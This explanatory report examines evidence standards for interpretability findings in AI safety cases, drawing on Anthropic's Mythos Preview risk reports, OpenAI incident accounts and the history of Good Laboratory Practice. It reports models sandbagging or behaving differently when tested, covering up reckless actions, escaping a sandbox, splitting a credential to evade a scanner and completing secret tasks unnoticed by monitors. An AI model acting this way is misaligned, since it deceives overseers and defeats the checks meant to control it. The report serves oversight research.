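# Evidence Standards for Interpretability Findings in AI Safety Cases

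## What is a safety case, and what could interpretability add to one?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model between its input and its output. A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. Developers of the most capable AI models have begun to cite interpretability findings when they argue that a model is safe to release. Interpretability evidence is a finding of this kind used to support a claim about the model. A standard for such evidence would specify what researchers must record, whether others must be able to repeat the work, and who should check it before a company or regulator acts on the result.

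*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Before that, a regulator typically wrote design rules and a company showed that it had followed them. After a run of industrial accidents, critics objected that a company could follow every rule without thinking hard about how its own plant might fail. The safety case required the operator to explain to a reviewer, who started by assuming the plant was unsafe, why it was safe.

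### The four parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea of a safety case to the most capable AI systems and divides a case into four parts: objective, argument, evidence and scope.

The objective defines what "safe enough" means. It can be a number, such as a yearly chance below one in ten million that the system causes an event that kills a thousand or more people, though the objectives in early AI safety cases will probably be vaguer. The scope is the model version, safeguards, users and period of time for which the conclusion holds. If further training after release takes the model outside this scope, the developer has to revise the case. The evidence consists of observable facts, such as test results, expert judgements or records of a procedure. The argument consists of smaller claims that together would imply the objective,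 along with the reasons each piece of evidence bears on its claim.

Suppose a developer wants to open a model to the public and argues that the model is simply not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, even if someone tried to use it for that. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case of this type, and with the evidence they list it comes down to roughly these sub-claims:

- A set of "red lines" covers the capabilities that would make a catastrophe possible. The evidence is a consultation with experts.
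- The model crosses none of the red lines. The evidence is a report on capability tests.
- Improvements that users or the developer may add over the next year will not carry the model across. The evidence is a forecast.

If the forecast is wrong, the safety case's conclusion no longer holds, however good the tests were. The forecast is therefore load-bearing evidence, meaning evidence whose failure would change the conclusion. A developer might also include an interpretability result that agrees with the capability tests, and could withdraw it without harming the argument. How much scrutiny a finding deserves depends a good deal on whether it is load-bearing.

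Safety engineers have doubts about how AI researchers have adopted safety cases. Feakins and colleagues point to an AI safety case that attaches evidence directly to a claim, without the argument that should connect them. They also object that such cases concentrate on release, whereas other industries build the case from the start of design and maintain it until the system is retired. Without that, they warn, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer risk, that a company under time pressure, with AI systems drafting the documents, can produce a coherent safety case that nobody in the company properly understands. Interpretability evidence seems especially exposed to this risk because few of the people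 who make release decisions can judge it for themselves.

### Why behavioural tests may not suffice

Once a model can do dangerous things, its developer can no longer argue that it is safe because it lacks the capability to cause harm. The developer then has to argue either that safeguards would stop the harm or that the model can be trusted not to cause it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released a pilot report in 2025 that it intended as roughly a safety case against misalignment, the risk that a model pursues ends its developers did not intend. Such a case makes claims about how a model would behave across an enormous range of situations, and testers can try only some of them.

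Behavioural tests put a model in a situation and record its response. Using the results to inform a release decision assumes that behaviour under test is a guide to behaviour in use, as *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) spells out. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, threatens that assumption because it may change the model's behaviour. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a model's capability to tell a test from real use and its propensity to consider whether it is being tested and act on the answer. A model could have the capability with very little of the propensity.

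If a model acts on its recognition that it is being tested, the test no longer measures what it is supposed to, as Li and colleagues put it. The model can then appear either safer or less safe than it is. It may behave well because of the test, or underperform on purpose so that its capabilities look harmless. It may also behave worse than it would in real use if it treats the situation as a simulation in which its actions have no consequences.

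Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model remarked so often that it was being tested that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews research indicating that reasoning models that state they are in a test behave much as they otherwise would. Evaluation awareness therefore does not make every behavioural result worthless, but it leaves a reviewer unsure how far to discount one. The 25 experts whom the UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026) draws on disagreed about whether scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving yield meaningful evidence at all.

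A model can recognise a test without writing anything about it, so counting how often it mentions being tested is not a reliable way to find out when it has recognised one. This is why researchers are interested in internal evidence. Two models might give the same honest answer, one because it generally answers honestly and the other because it has recognised that it is being tested. That difference might be visible in their internal computations even if it doesn't appear in the text. Researchers can also look for an internal sign that a model has recognised a test, suppress that sign, and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

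Interpretability gives testers more to examine, but it does not by itself make a test realistic. A model whose internals are being measured can still pick up on any cues that it is being tested. If it would plan something harmful only in real use, the test may show neither the plan nor any internal trace of it.

### What the methods can establish

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a long list of numbers. Each layer of the network then updates that list in turn. The numbers a model computes internally while processing an input are called its activations. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods for studying activations into those that read them and those that alter them. Reading activations shows what information a model represents, and altering them shows which of that information it uses.

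The simplest reading method is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property from a model's activations. They collect activations from labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, and fit a set of weights *w* so that the weighted sum *w · a* of the activations *a* is high for dishonest answers and low for honest ones. The probe classifies a new answer as dishonest if its sum exceeds a chosen threshold. If the probe sorts new examples correctly, the researchers can claim that the information is present at that layer, but not yet that the model uses it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the refusal of harmful requests as an example. A probe may predict refusals accurately from one layer even though a different concept, encoded in an earlier layer, causes both the refusals and the activations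 the probe reads.

Unlike a probe, which finds only what its makers trained it to find, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each list of activations as a sum of a few items, called features, from a very large dictionary. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the use of many features at once, in the hope that each feature will match one idea. People, or another language model, then look at the passages on which a feature is active and give it a label such as "flattery". Joshi and colleagues caution that the training produces one workable dictionary, and that others might have worked equally well. They also note that a good label predicts when a feature will be active but doesn't establish what the feature does in the model's computation. The same caution seems wise with a newer family of methods, surveyed by Huang, Yeh and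 colleagues (2026) in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, in which a second language model receives the activations and describes their content in ordinary sentences.

Researchers have to interfere with a model to learn what it uses. Activation patching, as described in the standard account, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), overwrites some of the activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again, inserting the activation from the Eiffel Tower prompt at one layer and position. If the model now answers "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the switch in this context. An unchanged answer is harder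 to interpret. *PatchLens* takes it to mean that the relevant information is elsewhere, but *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) shows that patching one place at a time can miss effects that arise from several places in combination.

Steering adds or suppresses a direction in the model's activations. The researcher replaces an activation *a* with *a + αv*, where *v* is the direction, which may come from a probe, and *α* sets the strength and sign of the change. If adding a "refusal" direction makes the model refuse more, the direction has some causal influence on refusal. Too large a change can damage the output altogether, in which case a reviewer can learn little from the result.

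Researchers can also patch or disable many parts in turn to look for a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that they claim produces a particular behaviour. All of these interventions support statements of the form "this component causes the behaviour", but only for the prompts the researchers tried and the kind of intervention they used. This restriction is easily left out of summaries. Joshi and colleagues add that a successful circuit experiment does not show that the circuit is the only place where the behaviour arises.

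A more demanding kind of claim concerns a single case, such as whether the model would have refused in a particular conversation if a particular activation had been different. Accident investigators would want claims of this kind. *Interpretability requirements*, Ward's guidance from a University of York programme on the safety of autonomous systems, lists incident investigation among the uses of explanations. Joshi and colleagues regard such claims as largely impossible to verify with the data researchers normally have.

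A safety case most often needs a negative statement, such as "we looked for signs of harmful intent and found none". In 2024, Roger Grosse of Anthropic built a hypothetical safety case around one in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (ASL-4 is a level in the company's safety policy for models well beyond those of the time). In the sketch, researchers identify "features of high concern", such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan, and the company withdraws the model if these features become active more than a handful of times in use. Grosse did not claim that any of the three sketches fully succeeds. *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* questions whether researchers would identify these features in the first place. Researchers label a feature by studying the occasions when it is active, but the argument relies on these features almost never being active. They might therefore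 be missing from the list, and the monitoring would then report nothing because it was not checking for them.

### Four questions about a finding

A safety case might contain this sentence: "A deception probe flagged none of 5,000 test conversations, so the model does not deceive its users." A reviewer could doubt this claim in four different ways.

Reproducibility means getting the same result from the same data, model and procedure. A rerun or good records would show whether the researchers did the study as they described it. They may have run the probe on an earlier version of the model, left out some conversations, or raised the threshold after a few flags appeared. Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), the legal regime for safety studies of chemicals and drugs, is largely an attempt to make it possible to check whether a study was done as described.

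A finding is analytically robust if other reasonable choices of method lead to the same conclusion. The analyst chose the layer, the training examples and the threshold, and a competent colleague might have chosen differently and flagged forty conversations. A result can be exactly reproducible without being robust, because a rerun repeats the original choices.

Validity is the degree to which a study measures what its conclusion is about. If a deception probe's training examples of deception all came from role-play, the probe may have learned to recognise fiction instead. Agreement between analysts offers limited protection, since they may all have used the same flawed examples. Buhl and colleagues ask reviewers to reproduce selected pieces of evidence and to judge whether the evidence is relevant to the claim, and reviewers who succeed at the first task still need to do the second.

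A method's sensitivity is the share of real cases of a hazard that it detects. A probe might respond to deception and still miss most of it, for example because it was trained on clumsy lies and the model's own lies are subtle. If the probe catches only two in ten deceptive conversations, finding none among 5,000 conversations is weak evidence that the model does not deceive. To measure sensitivity, researchers need conversations in which they already know the model was deceiving someone, and known examples of the most important hazards are hard to get.

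## How do developers use interpretability evidence in release decisions?

Anthropic followed its 2025 pilot with risk reports on later, more capable models. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff used heavily and a small group of outside partners received in April 2026. Anthropic considers whether the model might, on its own initiative, sabotage safety research, plant weaknesses in code, corrupt the training of its successors or copy itself to an outside server. It judges the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

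The company argues that Mythos Preview is unlikely to attempt any of these things, and that monitoring and security would probably catch or limit an attempt. Interpretability evidence supports the claim that an attempt is unlikely. The monitoring relies mainly on another Claude model, which reviews what Mythos Preview writes and does.

No interpretability finding seems to have decided who could use Anthropic's Mythos Preview. According to the *System Card* (2026), a public account of the tests on the model, the company decided against a general release largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting unknown flaws in software. Anthropic had earlier let staff use a first version from 24 February, after a 24-hour review of the model's alignment. The company later wrote that it had not been aware of the level of risk when it made that decision. Early versions sometimes took reckless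 steps to finish a difficult task, and in rare cases they appeared to cover this up. The company used interpretability evidence mainly to support its statement about how much risk remained.

### From reassurance to reliance

About thirty of the system card's roughly 245 pages cover "white-box" analyses, meaning studies of the model's internals. Anthropic's researchers monitored activations across a large number of transcripts from the model's training, examined the representations involved in destructive actions, and measured how far the model recognised tests without saying so. They also studied two cases in which the model covered up wrongdoing, one of which involved a way around a permission. Much of this work helps explain misbehaviour the company already knew about. This can help engineers choose a fix, but a safety case also needs evidence about misbehaviour that nobody has seen.

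The risk update uses much less of this material and gives it different weight in different places. It first comes up in a discussion of earlier models. A misaligned model might behave well for many months after release to avoid being caught, which would make its clean record poor evidence of alignment. Anthropic considers this very unlikely for models up to Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Mythos Preview, because they were not good enough at concealment to avoid a revealing failure over that time. The company says it is also reassured by the "limited amount of white-box interpretability-based investigation" it has done on recent models.

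That remark is one sentence long and refers readers to the relevant system cards for details. The evidence here is supplementary, since the argument about concealment would stand without it. Behaviour alone can't settle the question in this situation, so a strong internal finding would be especially valuable, but Anthropic does not claim to have one.

The risk update also cites expected progress in interpretability. One risk it considers is that Mythos Preview might insert harmful examples into the training data of a later model. Anthropic's reasons for thinking this would fail include expected progress in model diffing, which compares the internals of two models, and in training data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to the training examples that produced it. Anthropic rates the contribution of future improvements as weak, which seems right because reviewers can't check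 results that don't exist yet.

Evidence from the model's internals plays its largest role in how Anthropic handles evaluation awareness. Anthropic says it relies on two safeguards there, one of which is an experiment on the model's activations.

### The experiment on evaluation awareness

The experiment uses the approach from the previous section, which is to suppress the internal sign that a model has recognised a test and see whether its behaviour changes. The behaviour should get worse if the model had been adjusting it for tests, and stay the same if the model is well behaved in general.

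Anthropic calls its version of this idea "realism steering". Its researchers inhibited internal vectors related to evaluation awareness while the model took a range of alignment tests, and measured how its behaviour changed. The tests included automated audits, in which an investigator model puts the target model into situations that might bring out bad behaviour.

For each kind of misbehaviour, developers can compare how often it occurs normally with how often it occurs when the vectors are inhibited. Suppose the model normally helped with a harmful request in 2 audits out of 100, and in 5 out of 100 with the vectors inhibited. The difference of three percentage points would be an estimate of how much the model's recognition of tests had been reducing the behaviour, but with so few audits, it could easily be due to chance.

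Inhibiting the vectors modestly increased some forms of misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts (system prompts are the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins). The effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were "limited". Anthropic describes the overall pattern as in line with previous models, so it had run such an experiment before.

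If the vectors do represent recognition of a test, the increases mean that some of the model's good behaviour in the ordinary audits depended on that recognition, so those audits somewhat understate how readily it would help with harm. A developer could use the increases as a rough correction to its behavioural test results.

Anthropic mostly uses the result to assess whether evaluation awareness has undermined its alignment assessment. It concludes from steering and data from real use that this risk is low. In its overall assessment, the company writes that realism steering "did not show an increase in risk-relevant behavior", without mentioning in that sentence that some misbehaviour had increased. The two findings can be reconciled, because the report excludes intentional misuse and the increases were mainly in cooperation with somebody else's harmful aims. However, the effects on deception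 and power-seeking were reported as "limited" rather than absent, and the risk update gives no figures for them.

To check the conclusion, a reader would need several details that the risk update leaves out:

- How the researchers found the vectors, and why they think the vectors represent recognition of a test rather than, say, general caution.
- Which layers they altered and how strongly, and whether the model could still do its ordinary work.
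- How far the intervention reduced the model's recognition of tests.
- How many audits they ran with and without it, and the rate of each behaviour, with its uncertainty.
- What happened when they inhibited unrelated vectors to the same degree.
- How they decided which responses counted as misaligned.

Anthropic refers readers to the system card, which describes the experiment in about four pages. Even with a complete description, an outsider could not repeat the experiment, because Anthropic does not release the model's weights, the numbers set during training that a researcher would need to run and alter the model.

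The comparison with unrelated vectors helps to interpret the increases, because disturbing a model's activations may make it less likely to refuse harmful requests for reasons unrelated to tests. If unrelated vectors had produced the same increase, the experiment would have shown only that this model is easy to disturb. For the behaviours that hardly changed, the reduction in recognition matters. If the model had still recognised the test, perhaps through some other representation, that would explain why it did not become more deceptive.

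Anthropic acknowledges the second problem, writing that it has no direct evidence that realism steering would reliably reveal this kind of misalignment if it existed. In the terms of the previous section, the method's sensitivity is unknown. The company cites a 2025 paper by Hua and colleagues as some support for the technique in general, but adds that nobody has shown that it applies to Anthropic's setting. The researchers also did not use steering in their most realistic audits, which gave the model real tools on isolated computers and sometimes copies of the company's code. A model waiting for a convincing opportunity would be most likely to act in those audits.

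### How much depends on the experiment

Anthropic addresses evaluation awareness mainly with data from staff using the model for real work. This data is useful because it records the behaviour the company wants to know about, whether or not the model treats its situation as a test. Anthropic reports that it found the most concerning behaviours in the early pilot through complex internal use, not through its test suite.

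Ordinary work contains few extreme or hostile situations, however, so Anthropic depends on its audits to assess the model's behavior in them. The steering experiment is the only evidence it relies on to show that the model's awareness of being tested has not distorted the audits. The more realistic tools might also help, but Anthropic has not measured the improvement and largely does not count on it. Without the steering result, the company would have little basis for its claim about extreme situations.

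The interpretability evidence matters less to the report's overall conclusion. Anthropic examines six ways in which the model could cause serious harm. It rates the model's likely lack of inclination to do so as a moderate source of assurance in five of them and a weak one in the sixth. In each case, it also gives other reasons for thinking the risk is small, such as monitoring, code review or the limited damage that would follow. The claim about inclination itself rests on further evidence. Anthropic screened the training environments for incentives to seek power and tested whether the model could keep a secret. When told never to reveal a password, Mythos Preview could not reliably protect it through a long conversation with an investigator, and a model with a hidden aim would have to keep secrets much better than that.

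The "very low" verdict would probably stand without the steering experiment, though with less confidence. So for the report as a whole, the internal evidence is closer to supplementary than to essential.

That balance may not last, because some of the other support is weaker than for earlier models. Anthropic gives less weight to its good experience with previous models because the step up in capability from Opus 4.6 was larger than between earlier releases. Concealment is also becoming easier. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, the success rate when the model wrote long reasoning rose from about zero to 3.8 per cent. The audits also have a known blind spot, having recently missed a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to misbehave. As the other support weakens, the safety case for a future model could come to depend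 on the same steering experiment, even though the experiment would be no more reliable. A standard based only on the method, and not on how much the argument depends on it, would not account for that change.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) is an account of a comparable decision in which interpretability plays no part. OpenAI paused internal access to a model built to work on its own for very long periods after the model repeatedly worked around its restrictions. In one case, the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, so that it could post results on a public website. In another, a scanner blocked it from using a login credential, and it split the credential in two so that the scanner would not recognise it.

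OpenAI turned these failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and built a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI restored limited access because the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions and it judged those they missed to be of low severity.

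A reviewer can understand this evidence without knowing anything about activations, because the logs show what the model did. OpenAI acknowledges that the model does not always attempt the same misaligned action again in replays, because of chance and imperfect reconstruction. Some of the original evidence also came from the model's own explanations, and investigators would have had less evidence without them. When the model split the credential, it wrote both to the user and in its reasoning that it was doing so to get past the scanner.

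OpenAI has since moved towards more formal arguments. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. OpenAI would like this documentation to reach the standard of a safety case, but for now calls that an "aspirational north star". The proposal partly addresses the objection of Feakins and colleagues that AI safety cases start too late, at release.

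OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out safeguards for three stages: research, use by staff and release to outsiders. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a model has to pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next, and the company may stop training or cancel a release if the evidence falls short. Before staff can use a model outside its sandbox, OpenAI tests it for particular failures, such as evading security restrictions. OpenAI also recreates past sessions with its coding tool to see how the model tends to behave.

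During research, the company considers alignment too uncertain to rely on, and depends on containment and monitoring instead. It also assesses how easy a model is to monitor. A model that writes down its intention to cheat scores better than one that cheats without mentioning it. The evidence in this account therefore concerns what the model does and writes. Evidence from model internals may get a larger role, since OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Goodfire, an interpretability company, as one of the four outside assessors.

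Google DeepMind gives interpretability a supporting role in its stated approach to the safety of very capable AI. Its first planned line of defence against misalignment is to train the model to be aligned, with better human oversight of the training. Its second is to use monitoring and access controls to limit the harm if that training fails. It expects interpretability to make these measures more effective, but does not present it as a separate line of defence.

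### The limits of visible reasoning

Developers have relied less on activations partly because chains of thought are easier to read. A chain of thought is the reasoning that current models usually write out before they answer or act, and a monitor can search it for signs of a harmful plan.

Anthropic has "little confidence" that any frontier model's written reasoning gives a full and accurate picture of how it reasons. It argues only that a model which needs many steps of reasoning to carry out a plan will probably have to write some of them down. In one test, researchers replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model did just as well, which suggests that the exact wording had not contained hidden information useful to the model. Written reasoning therefore offers some protection against complex plans to misbehave, but less against misbehaviour that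 takes little thought, such as doing slightly worse work on purpose.

Training can also make visible reasoning unreliable as evidence. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning without changing its behaviour. Anthropic tries to avoid this, but a technical error exposed the chain of thought to the code that assigned rewards in about 8 per cent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The company does not know how much the error affected the model's reasoning. It reports no comparable exposure of its activation-based monitors, which it does not use in training. If developers keep internal evidence out of training, it could therefore remain informative even after written reasoning has become less so.

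The rise in the SHADE-Arena success rate is an early sign that visible reasoning may be starting to provide less assurance. Anthropic thinks this suggests a modest improvement in the model's control over its chain of thought, though the ability is still low in absolute terms and did not appear consistently across tests. The company also believes that Mythos Preview, like other recent Claude models, can do a little useful computation while processing meaningless filler, such as a string of numbers, instead of writing out its reasoning. This hidden computation is much weaker than ordinary reasoning because its steps can hardly build on one another.

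If models keep getting better at controlling their visible reasoning, demand for internal evidence will grow, but that evidence will not become more accurate as a result. A developer that can no longer trust a model's written reasoning may put more weight on a probe or steering experiment whose sensitivity nobody has measured. Developers still face little outside pressure to measure it. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk. AISI offers to help the industry develop better practices, which could later inform formal technical standards, but it does not seek to impose requirements itself.

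## Why was Good Laboratory Practice created, and what does it require?

AI developers largely decide for themselves how to record and check the findings they cite. Drug and chemical companies had similar freedom until the late 1970s. A company that wanted to sell a new drug or pesticide paid for the safety tests, often at an outside laboratory, and sent the regulator a report. American regulators mostly trusted that laboratories had run the experiments as reported. They introduced Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) after discovering that the country's largest testing laboratory had not run many of its experiments as reported.

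### Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories

Joseph Calandra founded Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) near Chicago in 1953. Schneider's *Faking It*, a 1983 magazine investigation that draws on grand jury testimony, cites an estimate that IBT carried out 35 to 40 per cent of all toxicology tests in the United States. IBT completed about 22,000 toxicology studies in a quarter of a century, and manufacturers used more than 10,000 of them to register products for the American market. Its clients included nearly every major American chemical and drug manufacturer, as well as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

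The scandal centred on long-term feeding studies, in which rats or mice eat a chemical for up to two years and pathologists examine their tissues for damage. One of IBT's animal rooms, which staff called "the Swamp", had a faulty watering system that sprayed the cages and flooded the floor. During one two-year study, 80 per cent of the animals there died. Many bodies rotted before anyone examined them, so nobody could tell whether the chemical had killed those animals. Technicians marked them "TBD/TDA", short for "too badly decomposed/technician destroyed animal".

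A 1981 indictment in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, *United States of America vs. Joseph C. Calandra*, alleged that IBT's managers had knowingly issued false reports on four products:

- For the pesticides Sencor and Nemacur, the reports stated that mice had eaten the chemical for 18 months, but the studies had lasted 14. The reports also described a comparison group fed benzidine, a known carcinogen, although no such group existed.
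- For Naprosyn, an arthritis drug, the report gave results from final blood and urine tests that nobody had carried out.
- For TCC, an antibacterial agent in soap, the report understated how many rats had died and included rats that had been in the study for much less than the stated two years. It also left out the conclusion of a pathologist hired by Monsanto, the manufacturer, that even the lowest dose had toxic effects.

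Philip Smith, a young technician at IBT, told the grand jury how some of this happened. According to Schneider, Smith could not find the final blood and urine results for Naprosyn, so he left those tables blank in his draft and told his manager he would not sign the report. The finished report had numbers in the tables and Smith's name on the signature page. A Canadian regulator later became suspicious about Sencor and asked for data on each mouse. Smith spent much of the next four or five months inventing a list that matched the false death table, and both the Canadian officials and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accepted it. They had checked whether the numbers were consistent with each other, but invented numbers can also be made consistent.

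Adrian Gross, an FDA pathologist, uncovered the fraud in April 1976 while spot-checking recent reports. In the Naprosyn study, none of the rats had developed cancer. Gross knew that some rats always develop cancer in a study that long, even when the drug is harmless, so Gross went to the laboratory to look at the raw data. The data contained the "TBD/TDA" entries, and rats that one part of the study listed as dead and another as alive. According to Gross and other investigators, IBT then began shredding its data. Much of the raw data on the weedkiller 2,4-D was gone by the time the Justice Department seized the laboratory's documents.

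Regulators in several countries spent years working out which IBT studies they could still use. They classed nearly 2,000 as primary research, and by 1983 American and Canadian scientists had declared the vast majority of these invalid. Common Dreams' *"Poison Papers" Snapshot* (2017), a campaigning article based on the transcript of a meeting between EPA and industry, reports that EPA first accepted that over 80 per cent of studies were invalid and later raised the figure to over 90. Those percentages presumably refer to the studies under review, not to all 22,000.

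EPA counted a study as invalid if the raw data did not support the final report or if the manufacturer had chosen not to audit it, so an invalid study was not necessarily fabricated. An invalid study also did not mean that the product was dangerous, and regulators could not tell whether the product was safe until somebody repeated the study. The manufacturer of Sencor and Nemacur repeated the mouse studies, and EPA found the new ones satisfactory. A U.S. Senate hearing record documents FDA's February 1977 notice that it proposed to withdraw its approval of Naprosyn. The drug company repeated the rat study, and Naprosyn remained one of its major sellers. In Canada, the makers of six other pesticides chose not to repeat IBT's research, and the government took those products off the market.

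In October 1983, a federal court in Chicago found three former IBT managers, Moreno Keplinger, Paul Wright and James Plank, guilty of mail fraud. It also found two of them guilty of making false statements to the government, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief*. Wright had moved from Monsanto to IBT, supervised much of the TCC study, and then returned to Monsanto.

### From inspections to rules

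Inspectors also found problems at companies that tested their own products. In January 1976, the newsletter The Cancer Letter (1976) described faults in the studies that the drug company Searle had submitted to FDA. In a study of the drug Flagyl, the pathology reports on individual animals did not always match the original autopsy records, and some of the original microscope reports were missing. Two Searle pathologists had examined the same rat tissues and reported different findings. Both may have been honest, but Searle submitted only the second report, so FDA could not take their disagreement into account.

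FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations* (1984) reports that the agency's inspections of toxicology laboratories found some problems so severe that in many cases it could not rely on the studies. By 1984, the agency believed that laboratories with such problems had been "the exception rather than the rule", a judgement that supported its proposal to relax some of the requirements. Still, even a rare problem is serious if it occurs at a laboratory that runs more than a third of the country's tests.

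Senator Edward Kennedy had begun congressional hearings in 1975 on falsified research in the drug industry, and the concern they raised led to Gross's spot checks. FDA proposed its GLP rules in November 1976 and published the final version on 22 December 1978. The rules took effect on 20 June 1979, four years before the criminal case ended.

Laboratories objected to the cost. More than 100 comments on the proposal opposed all or part of the requirement for an internal quality assurance unit, and some warned that it would force small laboratories out of business. FDA's commissioner, Donald Kennedy, kept the requirement and argued that better assurance about the data justified the expense. The nonprofit Project On Government Oversight (POGO) quotes this reasoning at length in a letter urging FDA to apply the rules to medical devices.

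FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations Management Briefings, Post Conference Report* (1979), a collection of answers to questions from laboratories, includes one estimate of the cost of complying with GLP. The president of a large laboratory said a long-term rat study cost about $250,000, up from $80,000 three years earlier, and attributed half of the increase, or about $85,000 a study, to GLP. FDA had no estimate of its own.

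EPA announced parallel rules for pesticides and toxic substances in November 1983, less than two weeks after the convictions. EPA (1983) linked the rules directly to IBT, whose data had supported the registration of products that later needed lengthy retesting. The rules mainly concerned toxicology. In 1989, EPA's *Good Laboratory Practice Standards* for pesticides extended them to field trials and to tests of ecological effects and pesticide residues.

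By then GLP had also become international. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, based its own Principles of Good Laboratory Practice closely on the American rules. In 1981, its members adopted a decision on the Mutual Acceptance of Data. If a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical according to the OECD's Test Guidelines and GLP Principles, the other members have to accept the data when they assess the chemical. The Test Guidelines cover the method for each type of test, such as how many animals to use, while the Principles cover how the laboratory organises, records and checks the work.

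A manufacturer can therefore use one rat study in many countries instead of repeating it for each regulator. The decision applies only to the data, so two countries can accept the same study and still disagree about whether to allow the chemical. The decision also gave laboratories a commercial reason to comply, since a study that did not meet the Principles might be useless abroad. The American and OECD rules still differ in their details, and FDA (2004) published a chart comparing them.

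### One study from protocol to archive

FDA's rules are Part 58 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. eCFR's *Title 21*, the government's online edition, shows that they were still in force in June 2026. The requirements below come from FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (1987), the text of Part 58 as revised that year, and are listed in the order in which a laboratory encounters them.

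Suppose a manufacturer wants approval for a new sweetener and pays a laboratory to feed it to 400 rats for two years. The laboratory might first run a short pilot study to find suitable doses. GLP does not apply to this exploratory work if the laboratory labels it as exploratory. The manufacturer still has to submit the pilot with its application, so it cannot hide an unfavorable result by calling the study exploratory.

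Before the main study begins, laboratory management names one scientist as study director, who is responsible for conducting the study and for interpreting and reporting its results. At IBT, the TCC study passed from one section head to another. The second told a superior that he could not report the study without disclosing all its inadequacies, and was told to play them down. A study director would face the same pressure, but would have to sign the report and take responsibility for it.

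The study director then signs and dates a written protocol, which the manufacturer has also approved. The protocol sets out the purpose of the study, the number and type of rats, the doses, the measurements and how often staff will take them, the steps to control bias, and the statistical methods. If the laboratory later wants to end the study early or add more rats, the study director has to record the change and the reason, sign and date the record, and keep it with the protocol. A reader can then compare the plan with what the laboratory did. FDA does not have to approve the protocol, so a signed protocol may still describe a poor plan.

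The protocol is specific to this study. For routine work, such as weighing animals or handling those found dead, the laboratory needs standard operating procedures, which are written instructions that apply across its studies. FDA's commissioner argued in 1978 that these would prevent systematic errors by making everyone work the same way. If one technician weighed the rats before feeding and another weighed them afterwards, two groups might appear to differ when they did not. The study director has to authorise any departure from the procedures, and staff have to record it. The laboratory also keeps every old version with its dates, so an auditor can check which instructions applied on a given day.

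The laboratory must also verify what the rats are eating. Someone must determine and record the identity, strength, purity and composition of each batch of sweetener, and test its stability. Staff label the containers, record how much of each batch they hand out, and check that the sweetener is evenly mixed into the feed at the right concentration. Because the study lasts more than four weeks, they also keep a reserve sample of each batch. These checks guard against errors like those described by an IBT technician, who testified that rats in two-year studies had more than once received the wrong compound and that the laboratory never told the clients.

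During the two years, staff produce the raw data: the original worksheets, notes, instrument readings and photographs. They write down each observation promptly, in ink, with the date and their initials. Anyone who corrects an entry must leave the original legible, explain the change, and sign and date it. When data goes straight into a computer, the laboratory must identify the person responsible for entering it. The study director must also make sure that staff record unforeseen events, such as a broken watering system, when they occur, and what they did about them.

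A quality assurance unit checks the work. Its members can be employees of the same laboratory, but they must be entirely separate from the people who direct or carry out the study they are checking. FDA explained in 1984 that a scientist working on one study could do quality assurance for another. The unit keeps a list of all the laboratory's studies, inspects each one while it is under way, and reports serious problems to management immediately. It also checks that the final report describes the methods accurately and that the results match the raw data, then signs a statement listing the dates of its inspections.

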